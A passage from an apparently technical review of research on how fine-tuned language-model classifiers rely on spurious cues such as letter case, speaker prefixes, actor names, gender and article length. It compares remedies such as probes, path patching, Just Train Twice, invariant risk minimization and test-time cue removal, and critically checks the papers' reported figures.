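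Sakib and colleagues also removed mentions of alcohol or smoking from the notes. For the fine-tuned model, removing mentions of alcohol lowered the false positive rate among drinkers from 32.4% to 26.9% and left the rate among other patients unchanged. The mentions therefore account for only about 5 points of the 20-point gap between the groups. If there were 145 drinkers, which would fit the percentages, the change corresponds to 8 patients. Removing mentions of smoking reduced the 29-point gap between smokers and other patients by 5 points.

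Most of the difference must therefore come from other features of the notes or patients. Some patients both drank and smoked, so removing one cue left the other in place. Gender mattered too, as with the biographies. Among drinkers with no recorded drug use, the fine-tuned model's false positive rate was 37% for men and 22% for women. The notes of people who drink may also differ in length, detail or wording. Comparing groups of patients therefore cannot isolate a single cue, as inserting a prefix into otherwise unchanged text can. Sakib and colleagues do not report how often drug use occurred with drinking or smoking in the training notes, so their results cannot be plotted against the cue's prevalence.

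### Article length in fake-news datasets

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, looked for cues by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another for the same task. The clearest case was fake news detection in Urdu. Fake articles in the Ax-to-Grind dataset average 117 words and real ones 35, while both kinds average about 160 to 170 words in Notri-Fact. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, on each dataset.

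The model trained on Ax-to-Grind had a macro F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles from the same dataset. On Notri-Fact, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles as fake, although only half of them were, and its accuracy was 50.1%. Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for this test, but that cannot be right, since labelling every article as fake would give about 0.33. The 0.005 fits the F1 for the "real" class alone. In the opposite direction, the model trained on Notri-Fact still had a macro F1 of 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind.

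Length is a plausible explanation, because nearly every Notri-Fact article would be long compared with the real articles in the model's training data, which averaged 35 words. The direct test of this idea was less informative. Haroon cut the Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words for both training and testing, and macro F1 dropped only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model did not need the full difference in length to do well on that dataset. But many fake articles were still longer than the average real one, and Haroon did not test the new model on Notri-Fact. It would be much stronger evidence if the original model began to label Notri-Fact articles as real once they were cut to 35 words.

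The other results make length a less convincing general explanation. Models trained on either of two English fake-news datasets, WELFake and ISOT, were about 50% accurate on the other. In WELFake, fake articles average 893 words and real ones 679, but the model received only the first 256 tokens of each article. Most articles in both datasets were longer than that, so most inputs were cut to the same length. Publisher style is a more plausible explanation. All the real articles in ISOT come from the news agency Reuters, and even simple classifiers based on word frequencies had an F1 of 1.000 on that dataset.

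For sarcasm, Haroon predicted that a model trained on tweets would fail on forum posts, which are about three and a half times as long. The paper reports repeated failure in one place but states elsewhere that a technical error prevented the experiment, so the result is not usable. Length would be an unlikely cause of such a failure anyway, because ironic and non-ironic tweets both average about 14 words, which gave the model no basis for associating length with either label.

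A classifier's failure on a new dataset can therefore show that its high score depended on something specific to the old one, but it rarely identifies the cue, because topic, publisher, writing style, length and the way people assigned the labels all change at once. Average lengths also do not show how often length predicts the correct label. Drawing a curve for the Urdu articles would require choosing a length threshold and resampling Ax-to-Grind to several agreement rates, as Singh did with MNLI, while keeping topics and sources as similar as possible.

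## Whether the content is unlearned or outweighed: probes and interventions

A classifier known to rely on a cue may lose accuracy on cue-free texts because it learned little about the content, or because it learned the content but gave the cue more weight. In the second case, an engineer can repair the model by removing the cue from new texts or correcting for its effect, whereas a model that never learned the content needs more training on better data.

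Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. After training at a cue share of 99% with capitals, Singh's Llama scored 49.0% on lower-case reviews. It may have learned nothing about sentiment, or it may have ranked the reviews correctly but treated lower case as such strong evidence for "positive" that it classified nearly all of them as positive. AUROC would distinguish the two, because adding the same amount to every review's log-odds doesn't change their order. With a content signal good enough for 93% accuracy, AUROC would be about 0.98 however large the added amount, compared with 0.5 for a model that had learned nothing. Singh reports only accuracy and looks for the cause inside the network instead.

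### Probes for the label and the cue

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal vectors without changing the network. If the probe can predict the label, the vectors contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract, though the network does not necessarily use that information.

Singh stopped at every tenth of the training run, averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each text, and trained two probes at every layer. One predicted the label and the other predicted the cue. Each probe has a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of vectors. If *w*<sub>c</sub> is the direction for the label and *w*<sub>s</sub> the direction for the cue, Singh's measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

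CDRE = |*w*<sub>c</sub> · *w*<sub>s</sub>| / (‖*w*<sub>c</sub>‖ ‖*w*<sub>s</sub>‖)

CDRE stands for correlation-dependent representational entanglement. It is 1 if the two directions are the same or opposite and 0 if they are at right angles. At a cue share of 99%, with 10,000 training reviews, the final values were:

| Cue and model | CDRE | Angle | Gap between aligned and cue-free accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
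| Capitals, Llama | 0.28 | 74° | 30.2 |
| Capitals, Gemma | 0.23 | 77° | 37.4 |
| Prefix, Llama | 0.007 | 89.6° | 14.0 |
| Prefix, Gemma | 0.009 | 89.5° | 11.5 |

The probes identified the speaker prefix perfectly or almost perfectly, but the prefix's direction in the model's representations was nearly at right angles to the label's. Singh concludes that a model can represent a cue without relying on it, and that a cue does harm when its direction lines up with the label's.

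The general point is sound, but the prefix is a poor example of it because Llama clearly used the prefix. Its accuracy was 14 points higher with the prefix in these runs and about 30 points higher in the sweep.

A classifier can have low CDRE and still rely heavily on the cue, because CDRE is measured with probes rather than the classifier itself. Singh trained the probes on a balanced set of examples, where the prefix doesn't help predict the label, so the label probe should learn to ignore it. Nearly perpendicular directions therefore suggest that someone with balanced data could read the content separately from the prefix, but they don't show how the model's own output layer combines the two. The measure also ignores how far the prefix moves a review's vector. If adding the prefix moves the vector 20 units along the cue direction, and the cosine between the cue and label directions is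 0.1, the vector still moves 2 units along the label direction. A simpler test would be to swap "Speaker 1:" for "Speaker 2:" and record how much the model's log-odds change.

#### How reliable the angles are

The plots in Singh's appendix show CDRE for the prefix at 99% running from about 0.09 to 0.15 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.14 for Gemma in the later layers, at least ten times the printed final values. CDRE for word overlap is similar in the plots, ranging from 0.10 to 0.15 for Llama and from 0.06 to 0.11 for Gemma. The plotted runs probably used smaller training sets, and the final values may come from a different layer, but Singh does not explain the discrepancy.

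CDRE also fails to rank the two models correctly on capitals. In the appendix plots, Gemma has a higher CDRE than Llama (about 0.33 against 0.27), although Llama had the larger gap in the sweep. In the larger runs, Llama had the higher CDRE but Gemma had the larger gap. CDRE does separate capitals from the other two cues, but three cues and two models are weak evidence that it can predict damage.

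The probe set for the film reviews had only 100 examples, which makes the angles noisy. In a space of *n* dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.8/√*n*. The weights of a standard probe trained on 100 reviews are a combination of the 100 review vectors, so the probe can use at most 100 dimensions, and two unrelated probes would have a CDRE of roughly 0.08. The plotted values are well above this chance level for capitals but not far above it for the prefix. For word overlap, with 500 probe examples, the chance level is about 0.04, so similar plotted values may mean more than they do for the prefix.

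The make-up of the probe set could create part of the contrast between capitals and the prefix. Singh describes the set as balanced, with a "50/50 shortcut mix", but this leaves open whether the cue was unrelated to the label. If half the reviews received their usual cue, capitals would occur only in negative reviews. The two probes would then have correlated targets, and their directions would tend to align. A probe for the presence of any prefix would have a target unrelated to sentiment. CDRE would therefore be higher for capitals even in a network that had never trained on biased data. Measuring CDRE before fine-tuning would show whether the probe set produces this difference.

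### Tracing an actor's name through the network

Altering the part of a network that processes a cue is a more direct way to find out whether the model uses it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this with actors' names in IMDB film reviews. They cut each review to two sentences around a name. In a small share of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced the name with one actor's name if the review was positive and another's if it was negative. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that reads text from left to right, and tested it on reviews with the original name, the name paired with the review's sentiment, or the name paired with the opposite sentiment.

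Inserting a name in just 0.1% of training reviews was enough for a misleading name to lower accuracy by 11 points on average. The drop was 33 points at 0.3% and 72 points at 1%, where accuracy fell from about 77% to about 5%. As with the speaker prefix, an ideal learner would follow the name at any share above zero, so these drops mainly reflect how many examples GPT-2 needed to learn to do so. When the names were sometimes wrong in training, GPT-2 relied on them less than an ideal learner would. At an agreement rate of 90%, a misleading name lowered its accuracy by 19 points, while an ideal learner with the same content accuracy would lose about 54.

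Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of the network responsible. They ran the model on a review with the misleading name, then again with a neutral name of the same length and gender, and stored each component's output from the second run. They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's output with the stored version. If this changed the log-odds a lot, that component helped carry the effect of the name.

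Most of the direct effect came from three attention heads in the last two layers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and these three copied it from the actor's name to the final token, where the model gives its answer. They depended mainly on the first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and apparently attaches information about the label to the name. When Eshuijs and colleagues transferred only this pathway's activity from a review with the misleading name to one with a random name, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when they changed the name itself. The pathway therefore carries more than half of the effect.

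Switching off the heads restored much of the accuracy without any further training:

| Review and name | Accuracy before | Accuracy with heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive, misleading name | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative, original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative, misleading name | 31.6% | 61.8% |

Turning off the heads reduced the average accuracy loss from a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Since the model could then classify these reviews, it must already have learned their content, and the name had outweighed it. A misleading name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points. Later heads can sometimes compensate for those that a researcher removes.

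However, this model had ample opportunity to learn the content, because about 99.7% of its training reviews contained no inserted name. The experiment shows how a cue can override content in a network, but not what a model retains when 99% of its training reviews carry the cue. Eshuijs and colleagues also studied only actors' names. A name occupies a few tokens that a head can single out, whereas capitals affect every token, so there may be no small group of heads responsible for them.

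They also used the finding to build a method for detecting unknown cues. It finds heads that strongly favor one label and traces the information back to individual tokens. This takes one pass through the network, compared with 3,000 for LIME, a common alternative that repeatedly alters the text. On reviews without inserted names, the method picked out ratings such as "4/10", which also let a model classify a review without using the rest of the text.

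### Penalizing entanglement during training

If harm comes from the alignment of the two probe directions, then keeping them apart during training should reduce it. Singh tested this at a cue share or agreement rate of 99% by adding a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty grows when the projections of the last layer's vectors onto the label and cue directions are correlated. Its weight was 0.1, and Singh retrained the probes every 10 updates after the first 50. The table gives cue-free or balanced accuracy for ordinary training, this penalty and another remedy, Just Train Twice:

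| Cue and model | Ordinary training | CDRE penalty | Change | Just Train Twice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | +10.0 | 67.9% | −1.7 |
| Capitals, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | +10.0 | 62.7% | +1.5 |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | +10.0 | 81.6% | +1.4 |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | +10.0 | 81.6% | +0.3 |
| Prefix, Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | −0.2 | 88.1% | +2.1 |
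| Prefix, Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | −0.2 | 88.9% | +0.7 |

The penalty raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases with capitals or word overlap, and lowered it by exactly 0.2 in both cases with the prefix. Results this uniform would be very unusual even if the true effect were 10 points every time, because the random choice of 2,000 test examples would usually make the measured gains differ by a point or so. Four independent measurements would agree to a tenth of a point no more than about once in 10,000 attempts. Differences between models, tasks and training runs should spread the results further. The paper does not explain the uniformity, so the penalty should be tested independently before anyone relies on the size of its effect.

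Singh presents CDRE as a guide to when the penalty is worth using, since the penalty helped with capitals and word overlap but not with the prefix. The appendix plots undermine this advice, because the prefix and word overlap had similar CDRE there, yet the penalty helped with only one of them.

The comparison with ordinary training is also uneven, because Singh needed a balanced pool of examples with known labels and cue values to fit the probes, and ordinary training had no such pool. A fairer comparison would add the same examples to the ordinary training set. Even a small pool could make a large difference, since in the experiments by Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 10 to 100 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences were often enough to change which feature a model used.

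Even if the gains hold up, they would not show whether the model had failed to learn the content or had learned it but given more weight to the cue. The penalty acts throughout training, so it could reduce the weight on a cue, force the model to learn more from the content, or both.

### Retraining on the first model's errors

Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) works without anyone identifying the cue. An engineer first trains a model normally and collects the training examples it gets wrong. If the model relies on a cue, many of these should be counterexamples to it. A second model then trains on the same data, with more weight on those examples. In Singh's version, the first model trained for two epochs and the second for three, with each misclassified example counting five times.

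With the capitals cue, Llama's first model made only 7 errors in 10,000, although about 50 training reviews contradicted the shortcut. Even if all 7 were lower-case negatives, counting each five times would raise the total weight of lower-case negatives only from 50 to 78, against about 5,000 lower-case positives. For an ideal learner with 93% content accuracy, this would raise cue-free accuracy from 73% to 76%, while reweighting all 50 would raise it to 84%. The method assumes that a biased model misclassifies counterexamples, so it finds almost none to reweight when the model has memorized them.

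Having more errors to upweight is not necessarily better. In the word-overlap runs, 100 training pairs contradicted the shortcut. Llama made 92 errors and Gemma made 291, so at least 191 of Gemma's errors were pairs that the overlap rule gets right. Giving those pairs more weight strengthens the training signal for the shortcut.

Just Train Twice performed below ordinary training in only one of the six cases in Singh's table, Llama with capitals, although Singh writes that it often did. In the other five it was 0.3 to 2.1 points better, and with the prefix it was the best of the three methods for both models. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. The results support the narrower conclusion that the method did little at 99%.

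### Removing the cue at test time

Editing the test texts gives clearer evidence, because it leaves the trained model unchanged. If accuracy returns when the cue is gone, the model must have learned the content. Matton and colleagues tested their math-grading and biography models this way. In math grading, they deleted the appended opinion. In the biographies, Claude Opus replaced gendered pronouns with "they", reduced first names to initials and removed other signs of gender, and a second model checked the result.

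At an agreement rate of 95%, the biography models trained on all tokens had an AUROC of 0.271 on the reversed test. Removing gender raised it to 0.919, close to the 0.938 of models trained on balanced data. For models trained only on the answer, removing gender raised it from 0.378 to 0.942, compared with 0.945 after balanced training. Both sets of models had learned nearly as much about the two occupations as models trained on balanced data, but they ranked most pairs the wrong way round because gender outweighed what they had learned.

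In math grading, the result depends on whether the training loss covered all tokens or only the answer. When it covered all tokens, deleting the opinion raised AUROC from 0.062 to 0.659, compared with 0.688 after balanced training. When it covered only the answer, deleting the opinion raised AUROC from 0.077 to 0.662, but balanced training gave 0.791, so these models had not learned some of the content.

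These figures include what the models knew before fine-tuning. The untuned models already had an AUROC of 0.619 on math without the opinion and 0.785 on biographies without gender, so the improvement over those values is a better measure of what fine-tuning taught:

| Task and training loss, cue removed at test | Untuned | 50% | 75% | 95% | Improvement kept at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, all tokens | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 65% |
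| Math, answer only | 0.619 | 0.781 | 0.772 | 0.662 | 27% |
| Biographies, all tokens | 0.785 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.919 | 83% |
| Biographies, answer only | 0.785 | 0.950 | 0.885 | 0.942 | 95% |

The last column, calculated from the published averages, compares the improvement at an agreement rate of 95% with the improvement at 50%. Math models trained only on the answer kept about a quarter of the 50% improvement when the agreement rate was 95%. They kept more than nine tenths of it at 75%, so nearly all of the loss came between 75% and 95%. On the reversed test, their AUROC had already fallen from 0.783 to 0.585 at 75%, so the opinion began to outweigh the content at agreement rates well below those at which it interfered with learning the content.

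The missing opinion does not explain the low result at 95%. Every training example contained an opinion, so a solution without one might have confused the models, but AUROC was also only 0.673 when Matton and colleagues inserted the "unsure" statement and 0.676 when they averaged the predictions over all three statements. The format did matter for the models trained on all tokens. With averaging, their AUROC was 0.700 at 95% and 0.724 at 50%, so there is very little sign that the content went unlearned.

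Gradient starvation fits this pattern. Once the opinion predicts the answer 95% of the time, most solutions contribute little to learning how to check mathematics, and the untuned models had much to learn about that. They were already fairly good at telling attorneys from paralegals, so they had less to learn from the biographies. The choice of epoch may also have contributed. For models trained only on the answer, Matton and colleagues kept the epoch with the lowest validation loss on the answer. If the validation data had the same association as the training data, a model that had learned the opinion but not yet the mathematics could have had the lowest loss.

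Small differences in the table may be noise, because each model was trained with a single seed and variation between runs could produce differences of several hundredths. For biographies with only the answer trained, AUROC was lower at 75% than at 95%, which no account of the cue's strength predicts. The drop from 0.781 to 0.662 in math is about twice as large as that difference, but the comparison is still worth repeating with more seeds.

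#### Good rankings with poor accuracy

Removing the cue restored accuracy less than it restored ranking. The math models trained only on the answer got 53.0% of solutions right with the opinion deleted, compared with 71.5% after balanced training. Their AUROC of 0.662 shows that they could still rank solutions somewhat better than chance, which accuracy alone would barely show. Deleting the opinion probably pushed most predictions towards the same answer. Biography models were less affected, with an accuracy of 84.9% against 86.3%.

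Matton and colleagues explain this with the ideal learner's sum of log-odds. Giving every text the same cue value can put many texts on the wrong side of the 50% threshold without changing their ranking. Averaging predictions over every cue value with fixed weights also preserves the ranking. Low cue-free accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to learn the content, unless someone has also checked how the model ranks the texts.

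They also tried weighting each edited version by the probability the model assigned to its text. In math grading, when the model was trained on all tokens, this gave an AUROC of 0.745, higher than the 0.688 from balanced training. Their explanation is that a model trained on every token also learns which opinion tends to follow which solution. If it assigns a higher probability to the ending "I think this solution is correct", that is indirect evidence that the solution is correct, so the weights provide a second prediction based on the content. When the model was trained only on the answer, it had not learned to predict the opinions, and the weighting did worse than a simple average.

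Test-time editing works only if someone knows the cue and can change it without altering the rest of the text. It may also discard useful information. On test data where the opinion was right as often as in training, deleting it lowered AUROC from 0.964 to 0.662.

### Training on groups where the cue varies

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) relies on the fact that a cue's reliability often differs between sources of data while the meaning of the content stays the same. An engineer divides the training data into groups called environments and looks for a classifier that suits all of them. Suppose a cue agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier that used only the cue should give it log-odds of 0.85 in the first and 2.20 in the second, so any single value is wrong in at least one environment. The usual form of IRM measures how fast the loss in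 each environment would change if all the log-odds were scaled slightly, and penalizes the square of that rate.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested this on Amazon book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, with three ways of linking a cue to the label. In one, they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the". In most experiments, they also made some labels wrong so that the content would not be too easy to use. On test data with the cue reversed, IRM was 7 to 58 points more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and cue. On data like the training set, it was 2 to 12 points less accurate.

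Only the output layer was trained, on fixed vectors from DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), so ordinary training could not have removed content from the vectors. For the film descriptions with inserted words, ordinary training scored 14.7% on the reversed test, while IRM scored 72.8% using the same vectors. The vectors therefore contained the information needed to classify the descriptions, but the ordinary output layer gave more weight to the cue.

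The cue's effect depended on how reliably the content predicted the label. In related runs on film descriptions, Grunenwald and colleagues left the inserted words unchanged and made 0, 10, 20 or 25% of the training labels wrong. After ordinary training, accuracy on the reversed test was 52%, 35%, 15% and 8%, respectively. The cue did more damage, though it was no more common, because the content had become weaker evidence against it.

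The pattern was similar for gender in biographies, where the agreement rate was 99% in one environment and 80% in the other. For five pairs of similar professions, ordinary training averaged 28.3% on the reversed test and IRM averaged 72.3%. For five pairs of dissimilar professions, such as rapper and nurse, the scores were 58.4% and 85.3%. For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%. That is still slightly below chance for a balanced test, so the cue probably kept some influence.

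IRM's advantage is less general than the main results suggest. In Grunenwald and colleagues' search for a penalty strength, the published figures show IRM doing worse than ordinary training on news articles with inserted words and no wrong labels (73.3% against 80.7% accuracy at the strength they chose), although they write that every version of IRM consistently did better. Ordinary training also did better in all 12 settings of that search in which a hidden common cause linked the cue to the label. They chose the strength by accuracy on reversed data, which an engineer would not normally have. Dranker, He and Belinkov had earlier found limited benefits from IRM when they used MNLI's natural genres as environments, and larger ones when they built environments that differed in the prevalence of a known bias.

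#### What pooled accuracy hides

The actor-name reviews show how an average can conceal reliance on a cue. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted a name in 5% of the training reviews. It always matched the sentiment in one environment and matched it 85% of the time in the other. They then tested each review in three versions:

| Name in the test review | Ordinary training | IRM with the strongest penalty |
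|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three pooled | 73.9% | 70.4% |

Ordinary training had a pooled accuracy 3.5 points higher than IRM's. But its accuracy varied by almost 30 points depending on the name, and the gains from helpful names made up for most of the losses from misleading ones. When the name was misleading, IRM was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary training. A test set that mixes aligned and conflicting examples can therefore give a higher score to the model that depends more on the cue.

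Averaging over labels can also hide how much a classifier still depends on the cue. With the strongest penalty, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews and raised it by 5.1 points on positive ones, so the average drop was only 4.9 points. The penalty had reversed the effect of one name without removing the effect of the other. With a weaker penalty, the average drop was larger, at 6.1 points, but a misleading name had almost no effect on positive reviews and a smaller effect on negative ones than under the strongest penalty.

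The share of training reviews containing names mattered here too, although the effect did not grow steadily. With names in 5, 10 and 25% of the training reviews, the ordinary classifier lost 18.6, 16.0 and 29.1 points when a name was misleading. GPT-2 had lost 72 points with names in only 1% of its training reviews. Some of this difference arises because the names in Grunenwald and colleagues' data were occasionally wrong. Another likely reason is that the frozen network averages a name's vector with those of all the other words, while fine-tuning can build a pathway that picks out the name.

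### Retraining only the last layer

A frozen network that has never trained on biased data can show what the pretrained vectors contain, but not how biased fine-tuning changes them. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022, tests whether the content is still usable after that fine-tuning. An engineer fine-tunes the whole network on the biased data, freezes everything except the output layer, and retrains that layer on a small set of examples in which the cue is unrelated to the label. If cue-free accuracy recovers, the network still represents the content and the old output layer gave too much weight to the cue. If accuracy stays low, the content is missing or in a form that a linear layer cannot use.

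Singh's label probe is almost the same: a linear classifier trained on a network's vectors for a balanced set of examples, after the network has been fine-tuned on biased data. Its accuracy on lower-case reviews would help to explain Llama's 49.0%, but Singh published only the angle between the probes. An accuracy near the 93% that Llama reached on unbiased data would mean that Llama had learned sentiment but that letter case outweighed it. Because a pretrained model already represents some sentiment, the same probe would also have to be run on the model before fine-tuning. If the two probes scored about the same, biased fine-tuning had added little to the model's representation of the content.
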